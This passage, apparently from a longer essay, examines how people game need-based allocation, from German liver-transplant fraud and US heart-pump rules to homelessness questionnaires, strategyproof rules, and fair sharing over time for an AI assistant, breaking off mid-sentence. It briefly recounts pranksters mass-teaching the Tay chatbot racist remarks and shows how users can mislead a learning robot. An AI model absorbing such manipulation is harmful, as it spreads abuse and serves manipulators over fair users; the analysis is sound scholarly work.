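Germany adopted the score in 2006. The scandal came to light in 2012 after an anonymous call about the university hospital in Göttingen. *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023) reports that investigators found falsified records in 75 percent of the cases they examined there. Some records falsely reported dialysis. Other cases involved patients who had tumours outside the permitted limits or had not gone without alcohol for the required six months. At another hospital, 32 percent of the cases involved manipulation.

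Auditors then examined the 2010 and 2011 transplants at all 24 German liver programmes. *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE, reports that they found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatement at four. Most programmes therefore either did not game the rule systematically or did so undetected.

Before the scandal, doctors had little reason to fear punishment. According to DW, the surgeon at the centre of the case had earlier faced allegations of falsifying data on more than 20 patients in Regensburg between 2004 and 2006. Prosecutors did not charge him because they considered it an administrative offence, and in 2008 he moved to Göttingen. Courts later acquitted him of all charges over the Göttingen cases, partly because falsifying the data had not been a crime at the time. Nobody could establish that a particular patient had died because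 of it. Exaggeration is generally difficult to punish because the person who loses out is often impossible to identify.

Germany made falsifying such records a crime in 2013. One doctor used to decide alone who went on the list, but now a committee that includes doctors not treating the patient decides. Inspectors also visit hospitals even without a specific suspicion.

The scandal may also have reduced the supply of organs. DRZE reports that 459 people donated organs after death in the first half of 2013, compared with 548 to 667 in the same period in earlier years. But *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* questions whether the scandal explains the longer decline, because public support for donation stayed high and the number of people with donor cards almost doubled in a decade.

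### Balloon pumps and the American heart list

Before October 18, 2018, the American heart transplant waiting list had three tiers, and most candidates were in the top one, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, so the top tier did little to identify the most urgent patients. The new rules based priority more on the type of mechanical support a patient was receiving. They moved stable patients who could live at home with a long-term implanted pump below patients on temporary devices, who moved up. These devices included the balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart.

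Doctors responded by changing treatment. Use of balloon pumps for patients awaiting a transplant rose by more than 300 percent, according to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, while use of long-term pumps fell. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic* found a similar pattern among patients with certain less common heart conditions. Most joined the list in the fourth tier but had reached the second by the time of their transplant. The rules included exceptions for such patients, but the patients seem to have moved up mainly because doctors gave them balloon pumps.

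This is harder to call gaming than the case of the ICU patient in the restaurant. Patients really did receive the pumps, and they had to meet strict criteria for poor blood flow. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart* offers innocent explanations for the changes in who received hearts. The policy deliberately favoured sicker patients, and better technology kept more of them well enough for a transplant. After the reform, fewer of the urgent patients in the study died or deteriorated while waiting, and three-year survival was similar.

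Even so, a doctor can have a good reason to use a heart pump that a patient doesn't medically need. Suppose the pump raises the patient's chance of getting a heart in time from 60 to 80 percent but carries a 2 percent risk of serious injury. Most patients would accept that risk, but each patient who moves up the waiting list this way makes someone else wait longer.

The 2018 reform corrected a system that had already been corrected at least once. Snyder cites a study of a 1999 change that made the most urgent heart category less subjective. Before that change, areas with more transplant centres had a larger share of recipients in that category, and afterwards the link disappeared. Yet by 2018 most candidates were in the top tier. A rule that works at first may need revising once doctors have had years to adapt to it.

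### False reports, real changes and advocates

A report of dialysis that never happened is a *false report*. Investigators can check it against treatment records and bills, and the threat of punishment can deter people from making one.

Giving a patient a balloon pump to move them up the list is a *real change made to qualify*, so an auditor would find the records accurate. In a more troubling example from Rehsmann, liver specialists said that delaying treatment for kidney failure can be in a patient's interest because failing kidneys improve the chance of a transplant. Tumours also bring extra points only within certain limits, such as a single tumour of two to five centimetres, so a patient can lose priority if their tumour is shrunk too much.

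Checking for lies won't stop people from letting a problem get worse to gain priority. The better defence is to change what earns priority, for example by letting patients keep their place when treatment improves their scores. An assistant that helps only with projects in crisis gives people a reason to let their projects reach one. It could instead promise people who ask early that they will keep their place if they solve part of the problem themselves.

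In the transplant cases, doctors exaggerated their patients' need. An advocate like this can make a false report or a real change, but needs a different response from someone who exaggerates for themselves. The patient may know nothing about it, so taking away their place could punish an innocent person. Appeals to unselfishness may not work either, because the advocate doesn't feel selfish. A doctor knows their own patient and will probably never meet the one who loses the liver. Similarly, someone who would be ashamed to exaggerate their own illness may feel obliged to exaggerate their child's.

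Some German doctors also had reason to think the six-month abstinence rule was wrong. Courts later held that it was unconstitutional because it excluded people from life-saving treatment, and since 2015 doctors have been able to request exceptions. A doctor who lied about a patient's drinking may have saved someone the rule should not have excluded, though another patient may have waited longer as a result. When many people lie to get around the same rule, its designers should check whether the rule is fair as well as whether they are enforcing it.

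Some motives were less sympathetic. A transplant surgeon told Rehsmann that "vanity played a big part in these manipulations", because colleagues asked how many transplants a surgeon had done but never how many patients had survived. His hospital's annual number of transplants had risen from 47 to 85 by the year the fraud came to light. A surgeon could want to save a patient and impress his colleagues, and might not know which mattered more to him.

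The German committees help in either case, much like the separate triage officers that Emanuel and colleagues suggested for the pandemic. An AI service could let a personal agent argue for Ana while a separate system decides the order. It shouldn't ban advocates altogether, since someone like Chloe, who asks for too little, may need one.

### People who report too little

Many American cities have ranked homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, in which reporting more problems generally means a higher score. Its questions cover topics such as self-harm, drug use and exchanging sex for money. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) describes its use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where more than 2,000 households took the assessment in 2019 and about 800 places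 became available. Because the score depended on people's own answers, exaggerating could have helped someone get housing, but the best-documented problem is that people leave things out.

*Racial and gender bias in self-reported needs when using a homelessness triaging* (Kithulgoda, Vaithianathan and Parsell, 2024) compared people's answers with official records. Black women were more likely than non-Black men in the same age group to under-report psychiatric hospital stays and time in jail. Shame or fear of how officials would react could explain this. But there was no significant racial difference in under-reporting of mental health crisis services, which might also carry stigma. Such comparisons probably detect omissions better than inventions, because someone who reports a hospital stay that isn't in the records may have been treated elsewhere.

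People also forget things, especially in a crisis. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *AHA FAQs Update Jan 2026* (2026) warns that asking sensitive questions during a housing crisis can be traumatic and produce inaccurate answers. Others may not understand what the interviewer wants to know. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) surveyed 45 staff who worked with the questionnaire in Los Angeles. More than two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious challenge, 52 percent said the same of clients' trust, and 50 percent of clients' understanding.

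The Los Angeles scores were not much better than random guesses at predicting who would later go to jail, be hospitalized or die. Black and Latino people generally scored lower than white people even when they were more likely to suffer these outcomes. The researchers cut the questionnaire from 35 questions to 19 and changed how much each answer counted, which improved accuracy by 11 percent and nearly eliminated the measured racial bias. They also reworded most of the questions and advised staff not to ask them at a first meeting. In a small trial, clients were comfortable with the new version, but that doesn't show that they answered more truthfully.

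It may help if the person already knows the interviewer. NLIHC, a US housing coalition, summarised a study in which repeated scores were more consistent when the same worker did each assessment, perhaps because people spoke more openly. An assistant that remembers a user might get a fuller answer than one that asks for their whole history in the first message.

### When stricter measures exclude people

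In the transplant cases, gaming was most common when doctors had discretion over the measure of need, a higher place on the waiting list could save a life, and checks were rare. Removing discretion helped with liver transplants in the United States, but it was not enough in Germany, where hospitals could misreport dialysis with little risk of punishment. Housing shows that people don't always exaggerate when the stakes are high and their answers go unchecked, particularly when the answers that would help them are humiliating to give.

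The obvious response to exaggeration is to rely on records. In 2020, Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire with a statistical model that uses official data, including health care, jail and child welfare records. The model estimates a person's risk of a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking or more than four emergency room visits in the next year. If one person will have a psychiatric stay and another won't, the model gives the first a higher score about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figures are 79 percent for frequent emergency room visits and 71 percent for jail. People no longer have to recount their worst experiences to get a score, and they can't easily raise it by exaggerating.

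But someone who can't get to a hospital has no hospital record. The Centre for Social Data Analytics acknowledges that people who use emergency rooms may be at less risk than people who need care and can't reach it. A model that learns to predict recorded visits can give a low score to someone with an untreated illness, and testing it against the same records won't reveal the mistake. KFF Health News reports that Black people are less likely to have a record of medical care because they are more likely to be uninsured and use less health care. The data also don't capture domestic violence well, so Allegheny staff still ask about it directly.

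Standard scoring can exclude people even when it relies on interviews. The US housing department's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System in King* reports that staff at one large Seattle-area housing provider thought the new scoring system was failing to prioritize some of their most vulnerable clients and sending them people with lower needs than those they used to house. These are impressions rather than measurements, and the staff may have preferred a system that gave them more control. But outreach workers who see someone every week may know things that a questionnaire or database doesn't record.

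An assistant that required a thermostat reading before helping with a broken boiler would face the same problem, because it would exclude a man whose thermostat is broken or who doesn't know how to send a photograph. It could accept a neighbour's word or a short phone call instead, though that would let a few false claims through.

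## Allocation rules that do not reward exaggeration

Asking for proof keeps an assistant from helping some people who exaggerate, but it also turns away some honest people. Economists have looked for a way around this tradeoff in *strategyproof* allocation rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. An assistant using such a rule could act on what people tell it without asking for proof or assuming they are honest.

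### Gibbard's theorem

Strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, are hard to find. Suppose five colleagues vote on which of three projects their shared assistant should take on. Two vote for project A and two for project B. The fifth, Maria, likes C best, then B, then A. If she votes honestly, A and B tie and a coin toss decides. If she votes for B instead, B wins, so she gains by misreporting her favourite.

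In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that nearly every way of making a collective choice can reward people for misreporting what they want. If people may rank the options in any order, a rule without chance is strategyproof, meaning it never rewards misreporting, only if one person dictates the result or only two results are possible. Chance helps a little, because a strategyproof rule can also draw lots among rules of these types, as Gibbard showed in 1978. For example, it can pick a voter at random and do what she wants.

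The theorem shows only that somebody could gain by lying in some situation, not that such situations are common or that people would recognise them. It also doesn't apply when preferences are more limited. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, describe three well-known cases. In one, everybody has an ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point. In another, people can pay money for what they want. In the third, each person receives one item, such as a house, and doesn't care who gets the others. An assistant's work often resembles one of these cases. For example, Ben mostly cares how many hours he gets, not how Ana and Dev split the rest.

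### One robot with several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's theorem to AI. In an *assistance game*, a robot works for a person whose goals it must learn by watching what the person does. When the robot serves only one person, both benefit if it learns that person's true goals. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, the robot serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, so each person may gain by acting as if they cared more about something than they do.

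Suppose a robot watches which temperature two colleagues choose when each is alone in the office, and sets the average when both are there. Ana likes 20 degrees and Dev likes 24, so they get 22. If Dev chooses 28 when he is alone, the average rises to 24 and he gets what he wants. In general, a person can get their ideal temperature by choosing that temperature times the number of people, minus the total of the others' choices (here 2 × 24 − 20 = 28). Fickinger and colleagues derived the same type of calculation for a common method of learning from demonstrations. A computer can do it quickly, so a robot's designers can't rely on cheating being difficult.

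People don't always have a reason to cheat. In an earlier version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a simulated person did best by demonstrating her wishes honestly when they largely matched the other person's, but did better by misleading the robot when they diverged.

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the chooser. Dev has to sit in a 28-degree office whenever he exaggerates. In their model, each person tries to maximise

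*β* × *R*(own choice) + the expected value of *R*(what the robot then does),

where *R* is the person's reward and *β* is how much the direct consequences matter compared with the robot's later action. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, everybody does best by being honest whenever *β* > *M*. For a single choice, the reason is simple. Choosing anything but one's favourite loses at least 1 unit of direct reward, which counts as *β*, and influencing the robot can't bring more than *M*.

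This condition is demanding. If *M* is 10, the direct consequences must count more than ten times as much as the robot's action. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, *β* must exceed *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's favourite option and their next best. When someone is nearly indifferent between their top two options, *γ* is tiny and *β* must be very large, because that person loses almost nothing by misleading the robot.

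Weaker consequences still help, as Fickinger and colleagues showed for three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Maria, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win and gives her 0.4. But if each voter also gets the direct reward of the option they vote for, with *β* = 1, Maria gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying. Across all the preferences a voter could have, the share for which a voter could gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

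An assistant could use this idea by learning how much a report matters to an employee from the hours she spends on it, rather than from how urgent she says it is. But this works less well for people who have little choice in how they spend their time. A woman with two jobs and a sick child may spend no time on her tax problem even though she could lose her house because of it.

The remedy also gets weaker as AI systems do more of people's work. If the assistant does nearly all of it, people's own choices matter little compared with what the assistant does for them, so *β* is small. The remedy should therefore work best for assistants that play a minor part in people's work, but people also have the least reason to manipulate those assistants.

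### Proportional shares and the uniform rule

If the assistant only has to divide hours, Gibbard's theorem need not apply, and the choice of rule matters a lot. One common rule divides the hours in proportion to requests. The four people in the running example ask for 23 hours in total, so each would get 12/23 of what they ask for. The *uniform rule* instead gives everyone what they ask for up to a common cap, which the assistant sets so that the shares add up to 12 hours.

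| Person | Hours asked for | Proportional shares | Proportional, if Ben asks for 12 | Uniform rule | Uniform, if Ben asks for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Ben | 6 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 12 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

With proportional shares, Ben gains almost 2 hours by doubling his request, and he could get all 6 hours he can use by asking for 17. The others have the same incentive. If all four doubled their requests, nobody's share would change, but anyone who stayed honest while the others doubled theirs would get less. Dev can use all 12 hours, so he always gains by asking for more, and the requests might never settle.

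Ben can see this without knowing anything about the others. *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2023) calls a profitable lie an *obvious manipulation* if its worst possible result is better than that of honesty, and proves that the proportional rule permits such lies. For example, if nobody may ask for more than 12 hours, Ben could get as little as 1.7 hours by asking for 6, but would get at least 3 by asking for 12.

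To apply the uniform rule, the assistant first divides the 12 hours by four, which gives 3 each. Chloe wants only 1 hour, so she gets it. That leaves 11 hours for the other three, or about 3.67 each. All three want at least that much, so that is what they get. If Ben asks for 12 hours instead of 6, he still gets 3.67. If he asks for less than 3.67, he gets what he asked for, which is less than he wants. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that this is the only strategyproof and efficient rule that treats people the same regardless of their names. In a shortage, "efficient" means only that nobody gets more than their ideal amount.

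Equal shares are also strategyproof, but *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) points out that they can be inefficient in this sense. If Chloe wanted only 1 hour, giving her 3 would waste 2 that the others could use.

Sprumont assumes that each person has one ideal amount and is worse off the further they are from it in either direction. His example is business partners sharing a fixed amount of work. Arribillaga and Bonifacio note that such a rule can still exist when people are indifferent across a range of ideal amounts, so it isn't a problem if extra hours would be useless to Ben rather than harmful. But Ben might want either a 6-hour rebuild of his website or a 1-hour repair. If 3.67 hours would leave him with a half-finished rebuild that is worse than the repair, he does better by asking for 1 hour, although his true ideal is 6.

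For people to make honest requests under the uniform rule, they must also care only about their own share. In *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation*, a study of suppliers and retailers, Liu (2012) attributes retailers' honesty under this rule to their independent demand, and examines what happens when they compete for customers. If Ben and Chloe were bidding for the same contract, Chloe might ask for hours she didn't need just to keep them from him.

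The uniform rule does not protect people who ask for too little. Chloe could use 4 hours. If she asked for them, the cap would fall to 3 hours and she would get that much, so she loses 2 hours by asking for only 1. Those 2 hours would have been worth 8 points to her but are worth only 5.3 to the three people who share them. Still, the assistant can tell her that she can ask for everything she could use and never take more than an equal share from people who want more, which would not be true under proportional shares. Hearing that may make it easier for a considerate person to be honest.

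The rule also ignores need and benefit. Dev gets as many hours as Ana, and the total gain is 33 points, compared with 50 under the rule that maximises benefit. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* shows that when a supplier has limited stock, no rule that makes retailers order honestly also maximises their total profits. The assistant can achieve 50 points only if it knows how much each person gains per hour. If it simply asked, Dev could say "6 points" and get all 12 hours.

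### Whether people are honest when honesty pays

A strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honest requests, because people may not realise that lying won't help them. In *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz had laboratory participants play retailers who order stock from a shared warehouse. The experiment compared the proportional and uniform rules with a *linear rule*, which cuts every order by the same amount. In the running example, the linear rule would give Dev 8.7 hours and Chloe nothing.

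According to Gürbüz, participants ordered what they really needed 45 percent of the time under the uniform rule and less than 10 percent of the time under the proportional and linear rules. When they did misreport, their orders were also closer to their true needs under the uniform rule. Participants exaggerated more as they learned that others were doing it. But those who misreported under the proportional and linear rules earned lower profits, partly because many of them misjudged how much to exaggerate.

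The uniform rule made people much more honest, but most orders were still false. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) looked for better ways to present the rule in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*. Pairs of participants divided 20 units, and each person earned less the further their share was from their ideal amount. When both just stated an amount, they reached the intended division about half of the time, often with at least one of them misstating their ideal.

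In another version, participants could see each other's tentative requests and the resulting shares, and adjust their own requests until time ran out. This greatly improved the results, though only 24 of the 160 participants used it. Letting one person go first helped a little. A fourth version started both people at 10 units and moved their shares one unit at a time until somebody stopped. In theory, this makes it obvious at every step that honesty is safe, and Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023) proved in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof* that a large family of rules has such a version. But the fourth version did no better than the simple one. People usually made the right choice at each step, but they had to get several steps right in a row.

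An assistant could therefore show Ben a slider with the hours he would get for each request. Once he sees that the number stops rising at 3.67 hours, he has less reason to ask for 12. The assistant should show him the cap but not other people's requests, which are private. Brown and colleagues did not test that version, so it might help less.

### Lotteries

An assistant can also put people in a random order and let each take as many of the remaining hours as they like. Nobody's place depends on what they say, and lying about what they want would only get them a worse choice. Schmelzer (2017), in *Strategy-proofness of stochastic assignment mechanisms*, compared this method with a more complicated one that also gives people no reason to lie, in which they start with random items and trade them. The random order produced better results because more participants made the choice that was best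 for them.

Lotteries are arguably fair, but they take no account of need or benefit. If a lottery set the order and each person in turn took all the hours they could use, Dev would get 4.5 hours on average, Ana 3.8, Ben 2.2 and Chloe 1.5. The average total gain would be 29 points, compared with 36 for equal shares. Dev does best because he can use the most hours, so he takes everything whenever he comes first. Giving better odds to people who report greater need would fix this only until people learned to exaggerate their need.

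### Costly checks

Checking claims can let the decision depend on need again, but checking everyone takes a lot of resources. In 2014 the economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman worked out the best way to give an item to one of several people when nobody can pay for it and checks reveal the truth at a cost. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) summarises their answer, the *favoured-agent rule*. One person, chosen in advance, gets the item unless somebody else claims a benefit above a threshold. Then it goes to the person whose benefit minus the cost of a check is highest.

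Suppose a service has one available appointment with a human adviser, and Ben is the favoured person. Checking a claim takes effort worth 2 points, and the threshold is 10 points after subtracting that effort. If nobody else claims more than 12, Ben gets the appointment and the service checks nobody. If Ana claims 15 and Dev claims 20, the service checks Dev and turns him down if he lied. Dev can't gain by exaggerating, because Ben gets the appointment if Dev's claim is small, and the service checks Dev if it is large. Ben has no reason to exaggerate, because he gets the appointment by default whatever he says.

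This saving disadvantages Ana when her need is moderate. If she would gain 11 points and Ben 3, he still gets the appointment because her 11 points, minus the points deducted for the check, fall short of the threshold. The service should therefore choose the favoured person carefully. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) considers a planner who doesn't know how likely different levels of benefit are. One good policy is to favour the person whose lowest possible benefit is highest. Favouring Ben for that reason isn't favouritism, as it would be if the service favoured him for signing up first.

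*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* finds that when the service can carry out only a limited number of checks, people do best on average by reporting honestly under the best rule. But somebody who knew what the others had reported could sometimes gain by lying, so the service should keep reports private.

### Ordeals and payments

Making people wait can partly replace checking how much they need help. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that burdens such as queues and tedious forms, which economists now call *ordeals*, can direct help to the people who value it most. If help is worth 20 points to someone in trouble and 5 to someone who is merely curious, a wait that is a burden of 6 points to each will deter only the curious person.

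The drawback is that the 6 points are lost, since nobody benefits from the waiting. Waiting is also harder on some people than others. If the person in trouble would miss a shift at work, her loss from waiting might be 25 points, and she would give up while someone with a free afternoon stayed. Long forms are also hard on people who are ill or frightened, or who read poorly.

Ordeals may stop working once people have AI agents. Software can wait for six hours or fill in a forty-page form with almost no effort from its owner, so long waits and forms would deter only people without an agent. An assistant that used ordeals would have to demand something people can't delegate, such as a phone call, which would exclude those who find calls difficult.

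Payments waste less because somebody receives the money. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Dev bids £30 for an hour and Ana bids £10, Dev gets it for £10. His bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so he does best by bidding what the hour is worth to him. Bade and Gonczarowski note that people grasp this more easily when the price rises gradually and they drop out once it gets too high.

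But a bid measures how much someone will pay, which depends on how much money they have. Ana gains twice as much from an hour as Dev, but if £10 is her food budget for two days, he will outbid her every time. Fickinger and colleagues cite unequal wealth as a reason to doubt that willingness to pay shows how much something matters to people. One partial remedy is to compensate the losers. *Trading places* (2015) studies auctions for places in a queue, including one in which the highest bidder goes next and the other customers share the payment. Ana might gladly accept £10 to wait if her problem isn't urgent, but not if her appeal is due at midnight. Another remedy is to give everyone the same number of credits to spend over time.

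### Sharing several resources

An assistant may have to divide computing, memory and staff time among people who need them in different proportions. The usual rule for computer clusters is *dominant resource fairness*, which Ali Ghodsi and colleagues introduced in 2011. For each user, it finds the resource they need the largest fraction of, then equalises those fractions across users.

*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) repeats an earlier example in which users A and B share a system with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so A mainly needs memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B mainly needs processors. Dominant resource fairness lets A run three tasks and B two. A then has 12 of the 18 gigabytes and B has 6 of the 9 processors, so each has two-thirds of the resource they mainly need.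 If users can run fractions of tasks, the rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misstating their needs. Nobody prefers another user's share either, and everyone does at least as well as with an equal split of every resource.

Real tasks usually can't be divided, and Metin shows that this lets a user gain by exaggerating. Suppose two users, A and B, run identical tasks that each need one unit of a resource, and there are 4 units. If both are honest, each runs two tasks. If B claims that his tasks need 3 units each, the system allocates enough for one task per user, which uses up all 4 units. B then runs three real tasks with his 3 units, while A runs one. The system may be unable to detect this without inspecting the tasks.

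Metin's alternative calculates in advance how many tasks each user gets and rounds down, which favours small requests. In this example, its basic formula would give A two tasks and B none, so B's lie would fail. But a user whose tasks really needed 3 units would also get nothing. Metin warns that people might understate the size of their tasks instead, and suggests a minimum size for requests.

Strategyproofness can also reduce the total benefit, by an amount that depends heavily on the number of resources. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) compares strategyproof rules with the fair division that has the highest total benefit. A division is fair if nobody envies anyone else and everyone does at least as well as with an equal split. For two resources and *n* users, the paper constructs a strategyproof rule and shows that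 the best fair division achieves at most 1 + 1/*n* times as much total benefit. That is at most 25 percent more for four people and 1 percent more for a hundred.

With three or more resources, preventing exaggeration can greatly reduce the total benefit. Lou and Luo proved that if a rule never rewards misreporting and guarantees everyone at least the benefit of an equal split, the best fair division can achieve up to *m* times as much, where *m* is the number of resources. Random choices don't help if every possible outcome must still meet that guarantee. So an assistant that divides computing and memory could get honest requests while losing almost none of the achievable benefit, but if it also has to divide social workers' time, it could in theory lose up to two-thirds. The loss in an ordinary week might be much smaller. Still, it may be better to divide the social workers' time separately,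 according to verified need, than to divide all three resources with a single formula.

### False identities

So far, each person has had one account. Suppose the assistant gives equal shares and Dev opens a second account under another name. The assistant now counts five people and gives each 2.4 hours, so Dev gets 4.8 instead of 3. With ten accounts, he would get 9.2 hours and the other three would get less than an hour each. Exaggerating doesn't help anyone under equal shares because the size of a share doesn't depend on what people ask for, but it does depend on how many people seem to be asking.

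The uniform rule has the same weakness. If Dev splits his request into two accounts that ask for 6 hours each, the cap falls to 2.75 hours and he gets 5.5 instead of 3.67. In a lottery for a single prize, a second account raises his chance from 1/4 to 2/5. With proportional shares, splitting his request changes nothing, because two requests for 6 hours count the same as one for 12, but he can get more hours from a single account just by asking for more.

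Fake accounts can also distort what a system learns. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the messages were and partly to how many there were. They expect that Tay would not have learned this from people's work accounts, where a racist message has consequences for the sender. But their paper mainly addresses extreme messages and leaves the problem of numbers open.

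The direct defence is to ensure that each account belongs to a different person. This is easy in a workplace, where the employer has a list of staff, but much harder on a free website. Asking for a passport would stop most duplicates but exclude people who have no passport or fear what the company might do with a copy. A phone number is easier to provide but also easier to fake. Giving every account an equal share also disadvantages honest people who share one, such as a family of four with a single subscription.

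### Combining the rules

None of these rules is enough by itself. The strategyproof ways of dividing hours remove the incentive to exaggerate need by ignoring what people report about it, so the assistant has to learn about need in some other way. It could reasonably reserve part of the time for serious needs it has checked and divide the rest by the uniform rule, with one verified account per person.

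Suppose the assistant reserves 4 of its 12 hours, gives them to Ana after a check, and persuades Chloe to ask for all 4 hours she can use. The uniform rule then gives each of the four people 2 of the remaining 8 hours. Ana rises from 20 to 32, compared with 26 under equal shares. Ben reaches 60, Chloe 48 and Dev 72, and the total gain is 32 points instead of 36. Only the reserved hours give anyone a reason to exaggerate their need, so the assistant can concentrate its checks there.

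| Rule | Exaggeration | Silence | False identities | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | Pays | Leaves Chloe half an hour | No gain from splitting a request | Ignored |
| Equal shares | Does not pay | No loss | Pay | Ignored |
| Uniform rule | Does not pay | Costs Chloe 2 hours | Pay | Ignored |
| Random order | Does not pay | Loses any hours not taken | Pay | Ignored |
| Favoured-agent rule | Leads to a check | Loses unless the person is favoured | Pay little if checks confirm identity | Counts if the claim is large |
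| Ordeals | Puts off those with little to gain | Excludes people who give up | Pay if software can wait | Counts, except where waiting is hardest |
| Second-price auction for one item | Does not pay | Loses | Do not pay | Distorted by wealth |
| Learning from consequential choices | Does not pay if *β* > *M* | Misses people with few choices | Not addressed | Counts where choices reveal it |
| Dominant resource fairness | Pays only if tasks come whole | Loses resources not requested | Pay | Ignored |

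## Fair shares over time

The uniform rule divides one day's hours without regard to what people received the day before. An assistant that serves the same people for months could follow it every day and still give some of them far more total time than others.

### How equal treatment adds up to unequal totals

Suppose a couple has three children, born three years apart, who each leave home at 18. The parents have one unit of care to give each year and always split it equally among the children at home.

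| Years since the first birth | Eldest | Middle | Youngest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 | | |
| 3 to 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| 6 to 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 to 21 | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 21 to 24 | | | 3 |
| Total | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

The middle child ends up 1.5 units behind because she is never the only child at home. Hertwig, Davis and Sulloway (2002), in *Parental Investment*, described this effect and called the parents' rule the *equity heuristic*. Wider age gaps make the difference larger, up to a point. If the children were nine years apart, the middle child would get 9 units and the other two 13.5 each. With still wider gaps, the difference shrinks because the eldest leaves before the youngest is born, so the middle child has the parents to herself for a while.

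Hertwig and colleagues found only one study that estimated total care by birth order and family size. It used surveys of how 1,296 families in Syracuse spent their time in the late 1960s. In families with three, four or five children, the middle children received less care over 18 years than the first and last. The study inferred these totals from a snapshot of many families and did not follow any child for 18 years.

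Equal totals can also hide a difference in timing. In the example, the eldest gets 3 units in the first three years of life and the youngest gets 1. Three years of undivided attention in the youngest's teens may not make up for that. Among British children born in one week of 1970, 68 percent of firstborns were vaccinated against measles, compared with 34 percent of those born fifth or later. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that parents with several children had less time to take the youngest to a clinic. Cost probably wasn't the reason, since health systems typically pay for vaccination.

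Price (2008), in *Parent-Child Quality Time*, found a related pattern in American time diaries. In families with two children, 74 percent of fathers and 63 percent of mothers gave both children equal time on the day of the survey, and the rest more often favoured the younger. But parents spend less time with their children as the children get older. Time with mothers in activities such as eating together fell from about 150 minutes a day at age 4 to 60 at age 13. The total time parents spent with their children seemed to depend mainly on the elder child's age, so by the time the younger turned 8, parents were already doing less with both. A firstborn got 20 to 30 more minutes a day with each parent than a second-born of the same age, which adds up to about 3,000 hours between the ages of 4 and 13. Price compared children from similar families rather than following siblings over time, so other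 differences between the families could explain part of the gap.

Whether these parents are fair depends on which comparison matters. *Equality of when?*, by Galanis and Veneziani, distinguishes three views. *Simultaneous segments* egalitarians compare people at the same moment, and would find nothing wrong with the equity heuristic. *Corresponding segments* egalitarians compare people at the same age, and would consider it unfair to Price's second-borns. *Complete lives* egalitarians compare totals over whole lives, and would consider it unfair to the middle child.

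None of the three is obviously right. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie pointed out that a society can contain great inequality at every moment without being unjust on the complete lives view. An assistant could ignore Ana all this year and Ben all next year, and their totals would match. But the simultaneous segments view includes no compensation for past inequality, so someone who went without last month would have no better claim today.

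When demand varies, an assistant that divides its time equally each day can still give people unequal shares over time. Suppose it splits 12 hours a day equally among whoever asks. A man who needs help on Sundays, when only one other person asks, gets 6 hours each time. A woman who needs help on Mondays, when eleven others ask, gets 1 hour. Each gets as much as anyone else who asks that day, but after a year he has had six times as much help as she has.

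### Lending and repaying

One remedy is to keep accounts. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) studied people who pool a resource, such as computing time, and need different amounts at different times. Each person owns a fixed share of the pool. In the main example, three people each own 1 unit a day. The first two want 2 units a day for three days. The third wants nothing for the first two days and 6 units on the last.

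When shares are equal and there is a shortage, the usual rule, *static max-min fairness*, applies the uniform rule separately each day. The first two people each get 1.5 units on each of the first two days, and everyone gets 1 on the third. The first two finish with 4 units each and the third person with 1, although each of the three wanted 6 in total and the third let the others use her share for two days.

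Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, works as follows:

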